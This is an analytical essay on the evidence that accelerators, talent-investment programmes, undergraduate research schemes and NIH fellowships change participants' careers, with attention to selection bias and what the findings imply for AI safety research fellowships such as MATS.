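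The outcome measures used in accelerator studies are the part that applies least well to AI safety. Money raised is a reasonable but imperfect sign of success for a company whose investors want a profit. For a research group that depends on a few donors, it may mostly reflect how well the group knows those donors and their preferences. If the donors' budget is fixed, a larger grant to one group may also leave less for another. Survival is no better as a measure, because a group can publish useless work for as long as somebody pays for it.

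Accelerator studies also track companies, while fellowships usually focus more on the person. In *Do Accelerators Influence Entrepreneurs' Future Careers?*, Yu, Cohen and Hallen point out that earlier research left it unclear whether accelerators affect what founders do after their current startup. If a safety fellow became a good researcher through a twelve-week project that failed, the fellowship would have succeeded, but a study using the methods of most accelerator studies would record only the failed project.

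## Does it work to back people before they have a project?

Unlike accelerators, which choose startups, talent investors choose people, often before they have a company, a cofounder or even an idea. Two of the best known are Entrepreneurs First (EF), which began in London in 2011, and Antler, which Fortune (2026) dates to 2017. The Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures also back people early, but they give grants and take no shares. All four have impressive alumni, but none seems to have published what happened to the people it rejected, and there is no well-known independent estimate of any program's effect. Research on scientists offers better evidence for funding people instead of projects, although those scientists already had strong records.

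### How Entrepreneurs First works

Entrepreneurs First assesses applicants as individuals, even those who already have a cofounder. It looks for ambition and for people who respond to problems by building things, and most of those it admits have a technical background. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford, one of the two founders, says it also looks for an "edge", a personal advantage that could become the basis of a big company. For example, someone might understand a new technology unusually well, or have seen, from inside an industry, a problem that software could solve.

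EF gives everyone it admits in London £6,000, which they never have to repay. This is about £2,200 a month, less than half of what MATS pays. Participants spend twelve weeks full-time in EF's office, testing ideas and possible cofounders. Greylock, which has invested in EF, says people there feel free to try several working relationships before committing to one.

After the twelve weeks, teams pitch to an investment committee. According to Entrepreneurs First (EF), a successful team gets $125,000 for 8% of its company, which values the company at about $1.6 million. The team can take another $125,000 if it moves to San Francisco and incorporates in Delaware. That second investment turns into shares on the terms of a later funding round. Funded teams spend another twelve weeks in San Francisco and finish with a demo day. People who don't get funding owe EF nothing, and some may find jobs at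 its other startups.

EF therefore risks only a little money on people alone. Its undated slides list more than 1,500 alumni and 250 companies, or about six people per company. If each company had two founders, about a third of participants started one. At the current London rate, six grants cost £36,000, much less than the $125,000 to $250,000 that EF invests in a team after watching it work for three months. MATS also makes a second decision, on whether to extend a fellow's funding, but it turns down few of the fellows who apply for an extension.

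### Antler, the Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures

Antler runs similar programmes in more than 25 cities. City AM's *Antler bets on the UK's next generation of founders* reports that its latest London residency admitted 80 people from roughly 10,000 applicants. One of the partners who choose them likes to ask applicants about the hardest week of their lives. In Australia, Antler picked 57 founders from 2,000 applications.

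City AM also reports that each of the 80 receives a £500,000 commitment. *Antler's New UK Terms* (Murphy, 2025) describes less generous terms. Antler invests in companies, not in everyone it admits. It starts with £125,000 for 8.5% of the shares, plus £85,000 that converts to shares later. It invests up to £330,000 more only if the company raises over £50,000 from professional investors within nine months. These sums total at most £540,000. Murphy describes £500,000 as what founders have left after Antler's fee, so the fee appears to be about £40,000.

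Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, announced the Thiel Fellowship in 2010. It takes roughly 20 to 30 young people a year. For most of its history, it has given each fellow $100,000 over two years to leave or skip university. Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen launched at George Mason University's Mercatus Center in 2018, has no fixed term or cohort size. Cowen makes most of the decisions himself, based on short written applications. Both programmes ask applicants what they plan to do, so they judge the project to some extent as well as the person.

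| | Length | Money | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF, London | 12 weeks, then 12 more for funded teams | £6,000 each, then up to $250,000 per company | 8% of the company, plus shares for any second investment |
| Antler, London | 8 weeks | Up to £500,000 per funded company, after the fee | 8.5%, plus shares for the later money |
| Thiel Fellowship | 2 years | $100,000 each for most of its history | University, for the duration |
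| Emergent Ventures | No fixed term | Grants of varying size | No shares |

The terms also change often. In 2020 Antler paid participants in New York $2,500 a month for ten weeks and invested $100,000 for 10% of each company it chose (NYU, 2020). *The Antler Disrupt Deal* (Jonsson, 2026) describes a newer four-week version that offers $400,000 to the teams that the investment committee approves. Results from one year's programme may therefore be a poor guide to the next year's.

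### What the published numbers count

EF advertises that 80% of participants find a cofounder within eight weeks. But people join EF to find one, and some would have found one anyway through friends or work. If only about a third of participants start a company, many of the pairs formed at EF must split up or fail to get funding.

The claim that over 80% of Antler's UK companies raise more money within nine months also leaves out the cohort members who didn't get funding. City AM reports that 13 startups from the April 2026 cohort shared £2.7 million, almost exactly the £210,000 each that Murphy's terms would give them. If that cohort also had 80 members, and each startup had two or three founders, about a third to a half of the members got funding.

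Estimates of how much EF's portfolio has grown in value depend on which earlier valuation is used. In 2021, Sifted counted more than 500 EF startups, together worth over $4 billion, and about one in ten of those on EF's website had reached a Series A round or beyond. A year later, *Stripe founders back Entrepreneur First in latest $158m round of funding* (Lewin, 2022) reported 626 companies worth more than $10 billion, 450 of them still operating. In March 2026, EF announced that its portfolio was worth over $16 billion and compared this with $3 billion in 2021. That is more than a fivefold increase, but the increase from the 2022 figure is only about 60%. The earlier totals may have used different definitions of value.

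The Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures mostly publicise names and projects. Neither seems to publish a success rate for everyone it has funded.

### Why a few winners make the results hard to read

Antler's *Newsroom* reports 12,000 founders supported, more than 2,000 companies and a total portfolio value of $26 billion. The five private companies that Antler lists as worth at least $1 billion each have a combined valuation of at least $23 billion, about 90% of the total. Lovable, which makes software for building apps, accounts for half the total. The companies outside the top five are worth about $1.4 million each on average. Many have had little time to grow, since Antler made more than 400 of its first 1,800 or so investments within twelve months (Antler, 2026).

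Some of the winners also provide little evidence about the residency. Walsh (2026) announces in *Dream* that Antler has become an investor in Dream, a security company on Antler's list of unicorns, after a $260 million round. Dream already had a founding team and government customers, so Antler can't have created it by introducing the founders.

These are also valuations on paper. Investors in private companies often buy shares with special protection against losses, and valuing every share at the price they paid makes the company look more valuable than it is. Rothschild & Co describes a ranking of investors that puts the average overstatement for unicorns at nearly 50%. In *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026), EF's chief executive, Alice Bentinck, acknowledged that EF had not yet sold any of its positions.

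Real payouts are just as uneven. Collaborative Fund, a venture capital firm, reports that eight companies produced nearly all the money its first fund returned to investors, and that one of them produced more than 70% of it.

Suppose a programme buys 8% of each of 100 companies for $100,000 apiece. Ninety fail, nine end up worth $5 million each, and one is worth $1 billion. If later share issues don't dilute its stakes, the programme has turned $10 million into $83.6 million. Without the one big success, it would have $3.6 million, a loss of almost two-thirds of its money. Here too, the average company value, over $10 million, is a poor guide to what a typical company is worth.

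If each company has a 1% chance of becoming worth a billion dollars, a cohort of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no such company and a 26% chance of producing two or more. A programme that doubled each company's chance to 2% would still tie with or do worse than the weaker programme in about 39% of comparisons between one cohort from each. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher would need about 2,300 companies from each programme. Clifford told McKinsey that EF produced about 120 a year, so it would take EF about 19 years to produce that many.

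A list of successful alumni is even less informative than an average, because it leaves out the failures and doesn't show who would have succeeded anyway. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is one of the Thiel Fellowship's most famous alumni. He circulated his proposal for Ethereum in late 2013, before he became a fellow in 2014, so the fellowship didn't give him the idea, though the money may well have helped him build it.

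A programme could learn more by following applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it accepted on more common outcomes, such as whether they start a company at all or still work with the same cofounder after two years. Clifford told Sifted that EF interviews applicants against set criteria, so it may already have the scores needed to identify near misses. Common outcomes are only a partial substitute, though, since a programme could help many people start small companies without producing any more large ones.

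### Are people a better bet than projects?

The best evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. They studied 73 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appointed in the mid-1990s. HHMI funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The paper compares them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on National Institutes of Health grants, which are typically shorter and tied to a proposed project.

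Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier paper. We would expect more failures along with more successes if HHMI led people to take bigger risks, but that combination is harder to explain if it simply picked rising stars.

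Because this was a matched comparison, the result may partly reflect promise that HHMI's reviewers saw but publication records didn't capture. HHMI also provided prestige and long, secure funding along with the freedom to change projects, so the study can't show how much the freedom alone helped. These scientists also already ran laboratories. Reviewers choosing recent graduates for a twelve-week fellowship have much less evidence to judge them by, and the fellows have much less time to recover from a bad start.

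Studies of startups suggest that the business idea matters more than the people running the company. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009), in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans to their stock market listings. The companies often changed managers but rarely changed their line of business. Clifford's experience partly supports this. He told McKinsey that few EF companies failed because of how the founders ran them, and that more failed because customers didn't want the product.

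But Kaplan and colleagues studied only companies that succeeded and already had a written plan. Before that stage, ideas seem much easier to replace. Hannah Leach, a partner at Antler in London, told City AM that it is "very rare" for founders to keep the idea they arrive with. The three founders of the startup Listo arrived with a music product they had developed for eighteen months and dropped it within a week. It seems reasonable to choose people first when changing the idea takes a week, and to examine the idea more closely when changing it would take years.

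### Whom early selection reaches

Clifford's main argument for Entrepreneurs First (EF) is that most investors treat the supply of founders as fixed. Someone who would make a good founder may have no rich friends, no suitable cofounder and no pitch, and an investor who waits for a finished proposal will never meet them. EF quotes John Flynn, whose speech company Sonantic was bought by Spotify, as saying that Sonantic would not exist without EF because he would not have met his cofounder. Like the founders who credit MATS, Flynn is well placed to know this, but he doesn't know whether he would have started another company.

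An investor with no project to examine has to rely on what the person has already done. EF asks for people who have "continuously outperformed their peer group", and has full-time scouts at Stanford, MIT, Yale and Princeton, among other universities. Such people usually have excellent alternatives, and some would have started a company within a few years anyway. Selecting earlier can therefore reach people who don't have a pitch yet, but still reach few who lack connections. A safety fellowship that chooses mainly by university and earlier publications has the same problem.

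### The mentor's project or the fellow's own

AI safety fellowships differ in how much of the project exists before the fellow arrives. Applicants to AI Safety Camp generally join a project that a research lead has already proposed. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology and physics, has encouraged fellows to build a project around their own discipline. At MATS, some mentors set the question and others let the fellow develop it.

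In a twelve-week fellowship, a fellow who takes four weeks to find a question has eight left to answer it. Working on a mentor's project avoids that delay, and the mentor probably has a better idea of what is feasible. But a fellow who only carries out someone else's plan gets little practice at choosing questions, and a good paper from that project is weak evidence that the fellow could choose the next question alone.

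*Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams* (2023), by Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, tested a similar choice with 939 students on an eleven-week startup course. The researchers randomly assigned teams to choose their idea, their members, both or neither. Teams that chose only their idea or only their members produced better pitches than teams that chose neither, and choosing the idea helped more. Teams that chose both had no such advantage. Boss and colleagues suspect that these teams became overconfident and stopped improving their ideas too soon.

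This is some evidence for assigning fellows a mentor but letting them choose the question, perhaps from several the mentor thinks are feasible. The evidence is limited because judges rated pitches, not research, and a good research question may be harder for a newcomer to AI safety to recognise than an appealing business is for a student.

EF's model applies more directly to people who want to found safety organisations. Clifford ran an EF programme in 2024 for founders who wanted to build companies that help a future with powerful AI go well. A research fellowship could borrow EF's trial period by giving fellows two or three weeks to test a question of their own, with a mentor's project to switch to if it fails.

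## Does early research experience turn students into researchers?

Undergraduate research programmes let students work on a real research project under an academic, usually for a summer or for a few hours a week during term. Participants go on to research degrees much more often than other students, but many of them had planned to before they started. Two randomised trials found some benefits from giving students early experience of research or science. Both measured whether students stayed at university and what degree they got, not how many became researchers.

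The National Science Foundation, a government agency, funds the best-known American programme, Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU). According to a 2018 University of Washington description of the programme's "Sites" branch, each grant paid a university or laboratory to train ten students for ten weeks every summer for three years. Students received a stipend and did research under a mentor, often a professor. They typically came from colleges that offered few chances to do research. The programme is close to a safety fellowship in length, pay and supervision, but the students are younger, and most still have a degree to finish when the summer ends.

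### Students who do research and students who don't

The Computing Research Association surveyed 793 American students who were about to finish computing degrees in 2018. Its *One Year Later, CERP Data Still Indicate REU Participation Relates to Graduate School Enrollment* reports that 31% of those with formal research experience had applied to graduate school, compared with 15% of those without it. Among those who enrolled, 50% of students with research experience and 26% of students without it entered a doctoral programme. If applicants in both groups were equally likely to enrol, students with research experience were about four times as likely to start a doctorate.

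CRA had found the same pattern a year earlier but acknowledges that repeating the result doesn't prove research experience caused it. A second survey with the same selection effect will show the same gap.

The selection effect could easily be large here. Redfield, Sidhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relationship Between Early Undergraduate Research and Academic Outcomes* that doctoral programmes give a lot of weight to research experience. A professor who has supervised a student can also write a much stronger reference. A student who already wants a doctorate therefore has a good reason to look for a research place. The place may still make a difference, because the application might fail without the reference, but it would have helped the student carry out a plan they already had.

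### Accepted and rejected applicants at five sites

Alan Wilson of Auburn University and his colleagues made a fairer comparison. They followed 88 students who got into one of five REU Sites in field biology or ecology between 2009 and 2011, and 88 demographically similar students who applied but were rejected. According to the University of Washington, where one of Wilson's co-authors works, the participants were 48% more likely than the rejected applicants to pursue a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

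How much a 48% increase matters depends on how many of the rejected applicants pursued doctorates. If 20% did, the increase means about ten more doctoral students for every hundred participants, and if 50% did, it means 24 more. With 88 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so chance could explain the smaller gap but not the larger one.

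Everyone in the study had applied, which avoids the problem LaLonde found when he compared trainees with people who had never sought training. But the sites presumably chose applicants by their grades, references and signs of interest in research, and demographic matching doesn't remove differences in these. A site that was good at spotting future scientists would produce this result even if its summer programme had no effect. Some rejected applicants may also have spent the summer in another laboratory, which would make the programme's effect look smaller.

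Wilson and colleagues also counted papers and awards, which are weaker evidence of a changed career because a summer project can itself become a paper. One student at the University of Washington's marine laboratory published his summer's work in a Royal Society journal and then went to Harvard for graduate school. He had come from Duke, so he may well have got into Harvard anyway.

Adam Summers, the co-author in Washington, said the open question was whether such programmes "actually boost people up or just stir the pot". He thought the study was good evidence that they boost people up. Summers has mentored REU students himself, and his reading seems a little generous because the comparison leaves out most of what an admissions committee sees.

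### Larger samples, matched on paper

*Making a difference in science education for underrepresented students* (2010) criticises most earlier research for covering only one institution or programme, and for asking alumni what had helped them. *Making a Difference in Science Education*, by Eagan and colleagues, avoids both faults by using surveys of 4,152 students across the country who hoped to major in a STEM subject, taken when they started college in 2004 and again in 2008. Eagan and colleagues compared students who had done research with students who had not but had a similar *propensity score*, which is the estimated chance that someone with their characteristics would take part. Those who had done research were more likely to say they planned to enter a STEM graduate programme.

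Students' own reports are weak evidence, especially when their programme has spent months encouraging them to give those answers. *Undergraduate Research Experience and Post-graduate Achievement Among Students from Underrepresented Groups* (Barker, Messier and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection and uses degree records instead. It covers 10,143 students at the 23 campuses of California State University. All had joined a programme that supports STEM students from underrepresented groups, and about a third had also done research under a professor. Barker and colleagues used propensity scores to make the two groups similar in school grades and test scores, subject, age, sex, ethnicity, eligibility for financial aid and type of campus.

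| Outcome | Entered as first-years: research / no research | Transferred in: research / no research |
|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's degree | 86% / 54% | 90% / 72% |
| Any further enrolment after a bachelor's degree | 54% / 35% | 57% / 42% |
| STEM master's or doctorate | 15% / 6% | 17% / 9% |

It is hard to believe that a research project raises a student's chance of finishing a STEM degree by 32 percentage points, as the top row implies. The timing suggests a simpler explanation. Students who drop out in their first year have had little chance to join a laboratory, so they end up in the comparison group almost automatically. Matching students on their characteristics at entry can't correct for this.

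Among first-year entrants who finished a STEM bachelor's degree, roughly 17% of those with research experience and 11% of those without it went on to a STEM graduate degree. This estimate assumes that nearly everyone with a STEM graduate degree had first earned a STEM bachelor's degree. Comparing only bachelor's graduates shrinks the gap from about nine percentage points to six. That adjustment is too large if research experience helped some students finish their first degree. But the remaining six points could still reflect selection, because the data don't include motivation or university grades, and professors presumably prefer to take on students who are doing well.

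Barker and colleagues also report that students who had done research were more likely to earn degrees outside STEM, although the relationship was weaker. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting the research experience itself. There is no obvious reason why a term in a chemistry laboratory would help someone earn a history degree, whereas general determination would make both STEM and non-STEM degrees more likely.

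Redfield and colleagues found much smaller differences in computing. They evaluated a programme at UC San Diego and UC Santa Barbara in which second-year and transfer students work in teams of four on a real research project for an academic year. A professor guides the research, and a "central mentor" meets every team weekly to help with goals, teamwork and basic skills. At San Diego, 97% of participants stayed in computing, compared with 89% of similar students who had not joined. At Santa Barbara, the figures were 100% and 92%. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Participants' later grades were about 0.08 points higher on a four-point scale, which could also be chance.

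Across the two campuses, 3 participants and 13 of the matched students left computing. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about one time in fifty, so I would not dismiss the difference in retention. However, the study includes only people who completed the programme, so the participant group leaves out anyone who quit both the programme and computing halfway through the year. About 90% of similar students stay in computing anyway, which also leaves a programme little room to improve retention.

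### Had they already decided?

Elaine Seymour and colleagues (2004) interviewed students at four liberal arts colleges about their summer research. The students were very positive about it, but few said it had changed their career plans. Mostly it had clarified or confirmed a choice they had already made. Other studies that Barker and colleagues cite suggest the same. In some, students who did research were more likely to have been interested in graduate school in high school, and in another, doing research did not change students' plans.

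Confirming students' existing plans to do research is less impressive than persuading students who had no such plans. If most participants already intend to do a doctorate when they arrive, a gap like CRA's or a high rate of doctorates afterwards is weak evidence that the programme changed their plans. Similarly, most of the people who entered AI safety after BlueDot Impact's course had already wanted to.

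But interviews with participants can't rule out a real effect. People tend to remember their plans as firmer than they were. Plans also often fail, and a student who is sure about research in June may have taken a job by the following spring. A programme that keeps such a student on the path to research has had an effect, even if the student would truthfully say that it didn't change what they wanted.

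### A lottery at Michigan

The University of Michigan's Undergraduate Research Opportunity Program places first- and second-year students on a professor's research project for about ten hours a week. Nagda, Gregerman and colleagues (1998) tested it in a randomised trial with 1,280 students. *Undergraduate Student-Faculty Research Partnerships Affect Student Retention* (2016), a US government review by the What Works Clearinghouse, gives the trial the Clearinghouse's highest rating for design.

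About 7% of the students in the programme left the university, compared with 10% of the control group. The review lists this difference as statistically significant, but it looks borderline. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points, as large as the difference.

The results also varied between groups. Among Black students, 10% of those in the programme left, compared with 18% of the control group. For white students the figures were 3% and 6%, and for Hispanic students 12% and 11%. Later figures in Inside Higher Ed show a larger difference for Black men, with 75% of those in the programme graduating, compared with 56% of a control group. The graduation rate for all Black men at Michigan was 57%, almost the same as the control group's, which makes it less likely that the applicants were unusually determined to begin with. Sandra Gregerman,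 who produced these figures, also ran the programme.

The effect plausibly arises because working with a professor every week makes a very large university less anonymous, which matters a lot to a student who might otherwise leave. The trial provides almost no evidence about whether research experience produces researchers, because it counts students who stay at Michigan as successes whatever career they choose.

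### Three summer programmes and a control group

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a larger set of outcomes, from an experiment that randomised places on three programmes for high-school students. An unnamed elite technical university in the north-eastern United States ran the programmes in the summers of 2014 to 2016, just before the students' last year of school.

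In one programme, about 80 students a year lived on campus for six weeks, took demanding courses in maths, physics and life sciences, toured laboratories, and received advice on applying to college. A one-week version included a single engineering project and a little of everything else. The third programme ran mostly online for six months and included five days on campus. Most of the students were Black or Hispanic, and their maths scores averaged two standard deviations above the national mean. Each year, more than 2,000 students applied, and 600 to 750 of them were entered in the draw.

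The university wanted its best applicants to get something, which complicates the results. The highest-ranked students entered a draw for one of the three programmes, with no control group. The rest entered a draw for either the online programme or nothing. No draw therefore compares six weeks on campus with no programme at all. The researchers had to add two comparisons together:

(six weeks − nothing) = (six weeks − online, top-ranked students) + (online − nothing, other students)

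An offer of the six-week programme raised enrolment at the host university by 11 percentage points more than an offer of the online programme. The online offer raised enrolment by 4 points compared with no offer, so the estimated effect of the six-week offer is 15 points. This estimate is correct only if the online programme would have had the same effect on the top-ranked students as it had on the others. Cohodes and colleagues found that higher-rated students mostly responded no differently, although the online programme raised their chances of graduating from an elite college by more than it raised other students' chances.

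The table shows the effect of an offer, in percentage points. Between 77% and 87% of the students accepted theirs.

| Outcome | Control group | Online | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | +4 | +6 to +8 | +15 to +17 |
| Any bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | +4 | +9 | +2 |
| STEM bachelor's degree within six years | 52% | +3 | +12 | +12 |

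Twelve more STEM graduates per hundred offers is a large effect for a summer programme and a remarkable one for a single week, but this estimate depends the most on adding the two comparisons together. In the part of the trial with a control group, the online programme's effect on STEM degrees was not statistically significant. Cohodes and colleagues also simulated the random draw 1,000 times to see what differences chance could produce, and neither residential programme differed clearly from the online one. The evidence that the programmes moved students to better colleges is firmer, because a direct randomised comparison showed that the online offer alone raised enrolment at elite colleges by nine percentage points.

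The paper also reports that the programmes raised potential earnings by 3% to 15%. This estimate is based on what earlier graduates of the same colleges and subjects earned, not on the students' own earnings, so it would miss any difference between the two groups.

### More applications, not more interest

The programmes did not make students more likely to plan on a STEM major. At the end of the summer, 93% of both the students offered a place and the control group planned to major in a STEM subject, and about 83% of both groups still planned to once they were at college. But more of the students offered a place carried out that plan.

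According to Cohodes and colleagues, the main reason was that they applied to better colleges. Only 32% of the control group applied to the host university, compared with 78% of students offered the six-week programme. Students with offers also reported applying to more elite colleges elsewhere, and fewer of them applied to only one college. The rise in graduation is about what their new colleges' usual graduation rates would predict, except that the six-week group did somewhat worse than predicted over six years. The students were only slightly better at answering a calculus question, and no more confident. Much of this comes from surveys that 85% to 90% of the treatment groups answered but only 65% of the control group did, so the details may be off. The data on applications and admissions to the host university come from its own records.

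Certification probably also helped at the host university, which admitted about 19% of the control students who applied. Of the six-week group, 78% applied. If the university had admitted them at the same rate, about 15% of the whole group would have got in, compared with 6% of the control group. Cohodes and colleagues estimate that the six-week programme also raised an applicant's chance of admission by 14 percentage points, which would take the share to about 26%, but this estimate is not statistically significant. The better odds may therefore have mattered as much as the extra applications. The university may have trusted its own programme's choice of students, or the students may have written better applications. At other elite colleges, the programmes gave applicants no clear advantage over control students who had attended another science programme that summer.

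### When a student learns to leave

A student who spends ten weeks in a laboratory and hates it has learned something useful that they might otherwise have learned three years into a doctorate. But this student counts as a failure in studies of persistence and in placement rates.

Suppose a summer programme takes 100 students, of whom 60 plan to do a doctorate. Without the programme, all 60 would start one, and 20 of them would leave after three years because research didn't suit them. With the programme, 15 of those 20 realise during the summer that research doesn't suit them and do something else. Five of the other 40 students discover that they love research and start a doctorate that they will finish.

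| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Start a doctorate | 60 | 50 |
| Finish it | 40 | 45 |
| Years spent on abandoned doctorates | 60 | 15 |

The programme produced five more researchers and saved 45 years of people's working lives, but a study that counted doctoral students a year later would show that it had reduced their number by ten. The programme is much like the accelerators that persuade founders to close a hopeless company early.

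As with those closures, we can't tell from the data whether the right people gave up. A summer is a small sample of a research career, and a student who had a dull project or a supervisor who was away for most of July may wrongly conclude that research is always like that. The students in the example also benefited from leaving only if they had something better to do. A programme that wants to count such cases as successes should record why people left and what they did next, and ask them a few years later whether they regret it.

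AI safety fellowships have an additional reason to do this, since many people apply because they think the problem is urgent, and they may not enjoy research or be good at it. Someone who learns in twelve weeks that they would be more useful as an engineer, a civil servant or a donor has spent the time well. If funders judge the fellowship only by how many fellows become researchers, its staff have a reason to talk that person out of leaving research.

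### What applies to a student fellowship in AI safety

The REU Sites are the closest match in format to AI safety fellowships, with about ten weeks, a stipend, a mentor and applicants who want to be there. But the evidence on them is also among the most exposed to selection bias. It is reasonable to expect a summer fellowship to have some effect on whether students go on to research, but one much smaller than the raw gaps. The 48% figure is better treated as an upper guess than as a forecast.

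Michigan's result probably applies least to AI safety fellowships, because it concerns students at risk of leaving university, and few people who win a place on a selective fellowship are likely to drop out. Programmes such as the Meyerhoff Scholars also differ from a single summer of research because they support the same undergraduates for years.

The result of the high-school trial depends heavily on the students' age. They were about to apply to college, and many didn't know which colleges to consider. Physicians who enter a research programme after medical school, as some do at the National Institutes of Health, have already made most of these choices. An undergraduate in a safety fellowship is somewhere between the two, having chosen a college but not yet a doctoral programme, supervisor or first employer. Help with that next application could matter as much as the research project,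 and it would take a few hours with someone who knows which groups are hiring and what a good application looks like.

In the high-school trial, better-off students (those who did not receive subsidised school lunches) gained more than poorer students, particularly in graduating from elite colleges and in earning STEM degrees. Cohodes and colleagues suggest that better-off students may have found it easier to act on what they had learned, because they worried less about the cost of college or about settling in. A safety fellowship that tells students about an unpaid research visit or a doctorate abroad may run into the same problem unless it can also help pay for the move.

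## Do prestigious research fellowships and grants change careers?

A research fellowship pays a person to do research for a few years, and a research grant pays for a particular project. Most winners of either do well afterwards, but reviewers picked them because they looked likely to. Comparisons with applicants who narrowly lost suggest that winning often leads to more funding later but adds little to how much research people publish. The largest estimated effects come from a programme that moved young doctors from hospitals to laboratories.

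### Doctors who wanted to avoid Vietnam

The Associate Training Programs of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, are the closest precedent for a research training fellowship. Starting in 1953, they brought recent medical graduates to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to work under experienced scientists for two or three years. The programs aimed to teach associates how to do research more than to produce research. Associates could take evening courses in basic science. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH, thought it important that they chose their own research problems.

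During the Vietnam War, a place at the NIH also counted as military service, which most young doctors would otherwise have had to do elsewhere. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) estimates that about 21% of eligible male graduates applied in 1963. Anecdotal accounts put the share close to 80% by 1971. Soon after the draft ended, the NIH could not fill its places.

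The draft helps researchers study whether fellowships change careers because it brought in many doctors who had no plans for a research career. Applicants rejected from an ordinary fellowship often become researchers anyway, so being accepted can make little difference to what people do. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the government's infectious disease institute, said he came because he "didn't have any choice". He thought that without the programme he would probably have been practising medicine in Manhattan.

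But the NIH, not the draft, decided who got in. It screened applications on paper, then invited a few applicants to interview with particular laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues compared 1,929 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and attended with 1,146 who reached the interviews but did not attend. Historians had thought the second group's index cards no longer existed until an archivist found them in 2015. The researchers traced the men's careers up to 2017 and lost track of only 13.

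They weighted the two groups to resemble each other in medical school, planned hospital, earlier publications and other recorded characteristics. Men counted more if their records made them less likely to be in their group. For example, an attendee with an estimated 25% chance of attending counted four times.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
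| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| First job in academia | 76% | 57% | +11 points |
| Publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | +64% |
| Reached the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds multiplied by 1.8 |

The "research elite" here means winners of a Nobel Prize or one of a few other high honours. Seven attendees won a Nobel Prize, compared with none of the others.

The programme doubled attendees' odds of choosing a research job, which the paper's summary wrongly describes as making them twice as likely to choose one. If about 46% would have taken such a job without the programme, an increase of 17 points makes them about 1.4 times as likely to do so. That is still a large effect, and it lasted, although some attendees later left research and only 52% had a research job at the end of their careers.

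### Were the two groups of doctors comparable?

The attendees had stronger records. About 45% of them had published something by around the time they applied, compared with 33% of the others. (The paper's text reverses these figures, but only this order fits the overall average it reports.) Attendees had also applied to more NIH institutes, an average of 3.9 compared with 2.9, which may mean they were more motivated. Weighting can correct for differences like these, but not for anything that only the interviewers saw.

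Azoulay and colleagues argue that the interviewers learned little about applicants, citing research showing that unstructured interviews add almost nothing to a written record. In 1979 a Texas medical school had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did as well as their classmates. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got his place partly because his interviewer's wife was a poet and he had studied literature. Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, the estimated effect on later publications was at least as large as for all applicants.

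These arguments make it less likely that the NIH could spot future Nobel laureates, but spotting the applicants who were excited about laboratory work would have been easier. Many applicants mainly wanted to avoid the war, and an interviewer might well have noticed the difference. The Texas students all wanted to be doctors, so their results provide little evidence on whether interviewers can do this. The NIH also kept no record of its offers, so some of the 1,146 may have turned one down because they preferred to treat patients. The researchers calculated that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than the recorded ones to explain away the effects on research output. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because there is little on record about a young doctor who has published nothing.

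The programme probably turned some doctors into researchers, since only a lot of hidden selection could account for all 17 points. The true effect could easily be several points smaller.

It is also unclear what the programme replaced. Attendees took only about six months longer than the others to finish their training, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign that the others got research training elsewhere. However, they count military service as training, so two years in a naval hospital would look the same as two years in a university laboratory. In a better check, they left out 218 men who had gone straight from residency to an independent job and so had probably done the least research. The effects did not shrink, which suggests that the NIH offered something that ordinary research training did not.

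Part of what attendees gained may have been a way of working. Basic science made up 20% of their published articles, compared with 11% for non-attendees, and they also did more research connecting laboratory findings to patients. Prestige alone would not obviously change the kind of research a person does, although people who already liked laboratory work may have been more likely to get in.

Men who stayed for two years published 49% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for three published 106% more. Azoulay and colleagues see this as evidence that skills mattered more than the NIH's name, because a third year adds little to a résumé. But the mentors had watched these men work for two years before the third began, and presumably kept the best. A comparison between MATS fellows who get an extension and those who don't would have the same problem.

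Attendees also displaced fewer other candidates than they would have in a field with a fixed number of posts, because the number of faculty members at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005.

### One more paper in five years

Most studies that compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff are about people who are already researchers. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, analyzed all applications between 1980 and 2000 for NIH fellowships for recent PhD graduates. Winning one led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

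The same economists studied the NIH's standard research grants, known as R01s, over the same period. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* again estimates a gain of about one publication over five years, this time an increase of only 7%. The 2011 version of the paper gives the value of an R01 as roughly $1.7 million.

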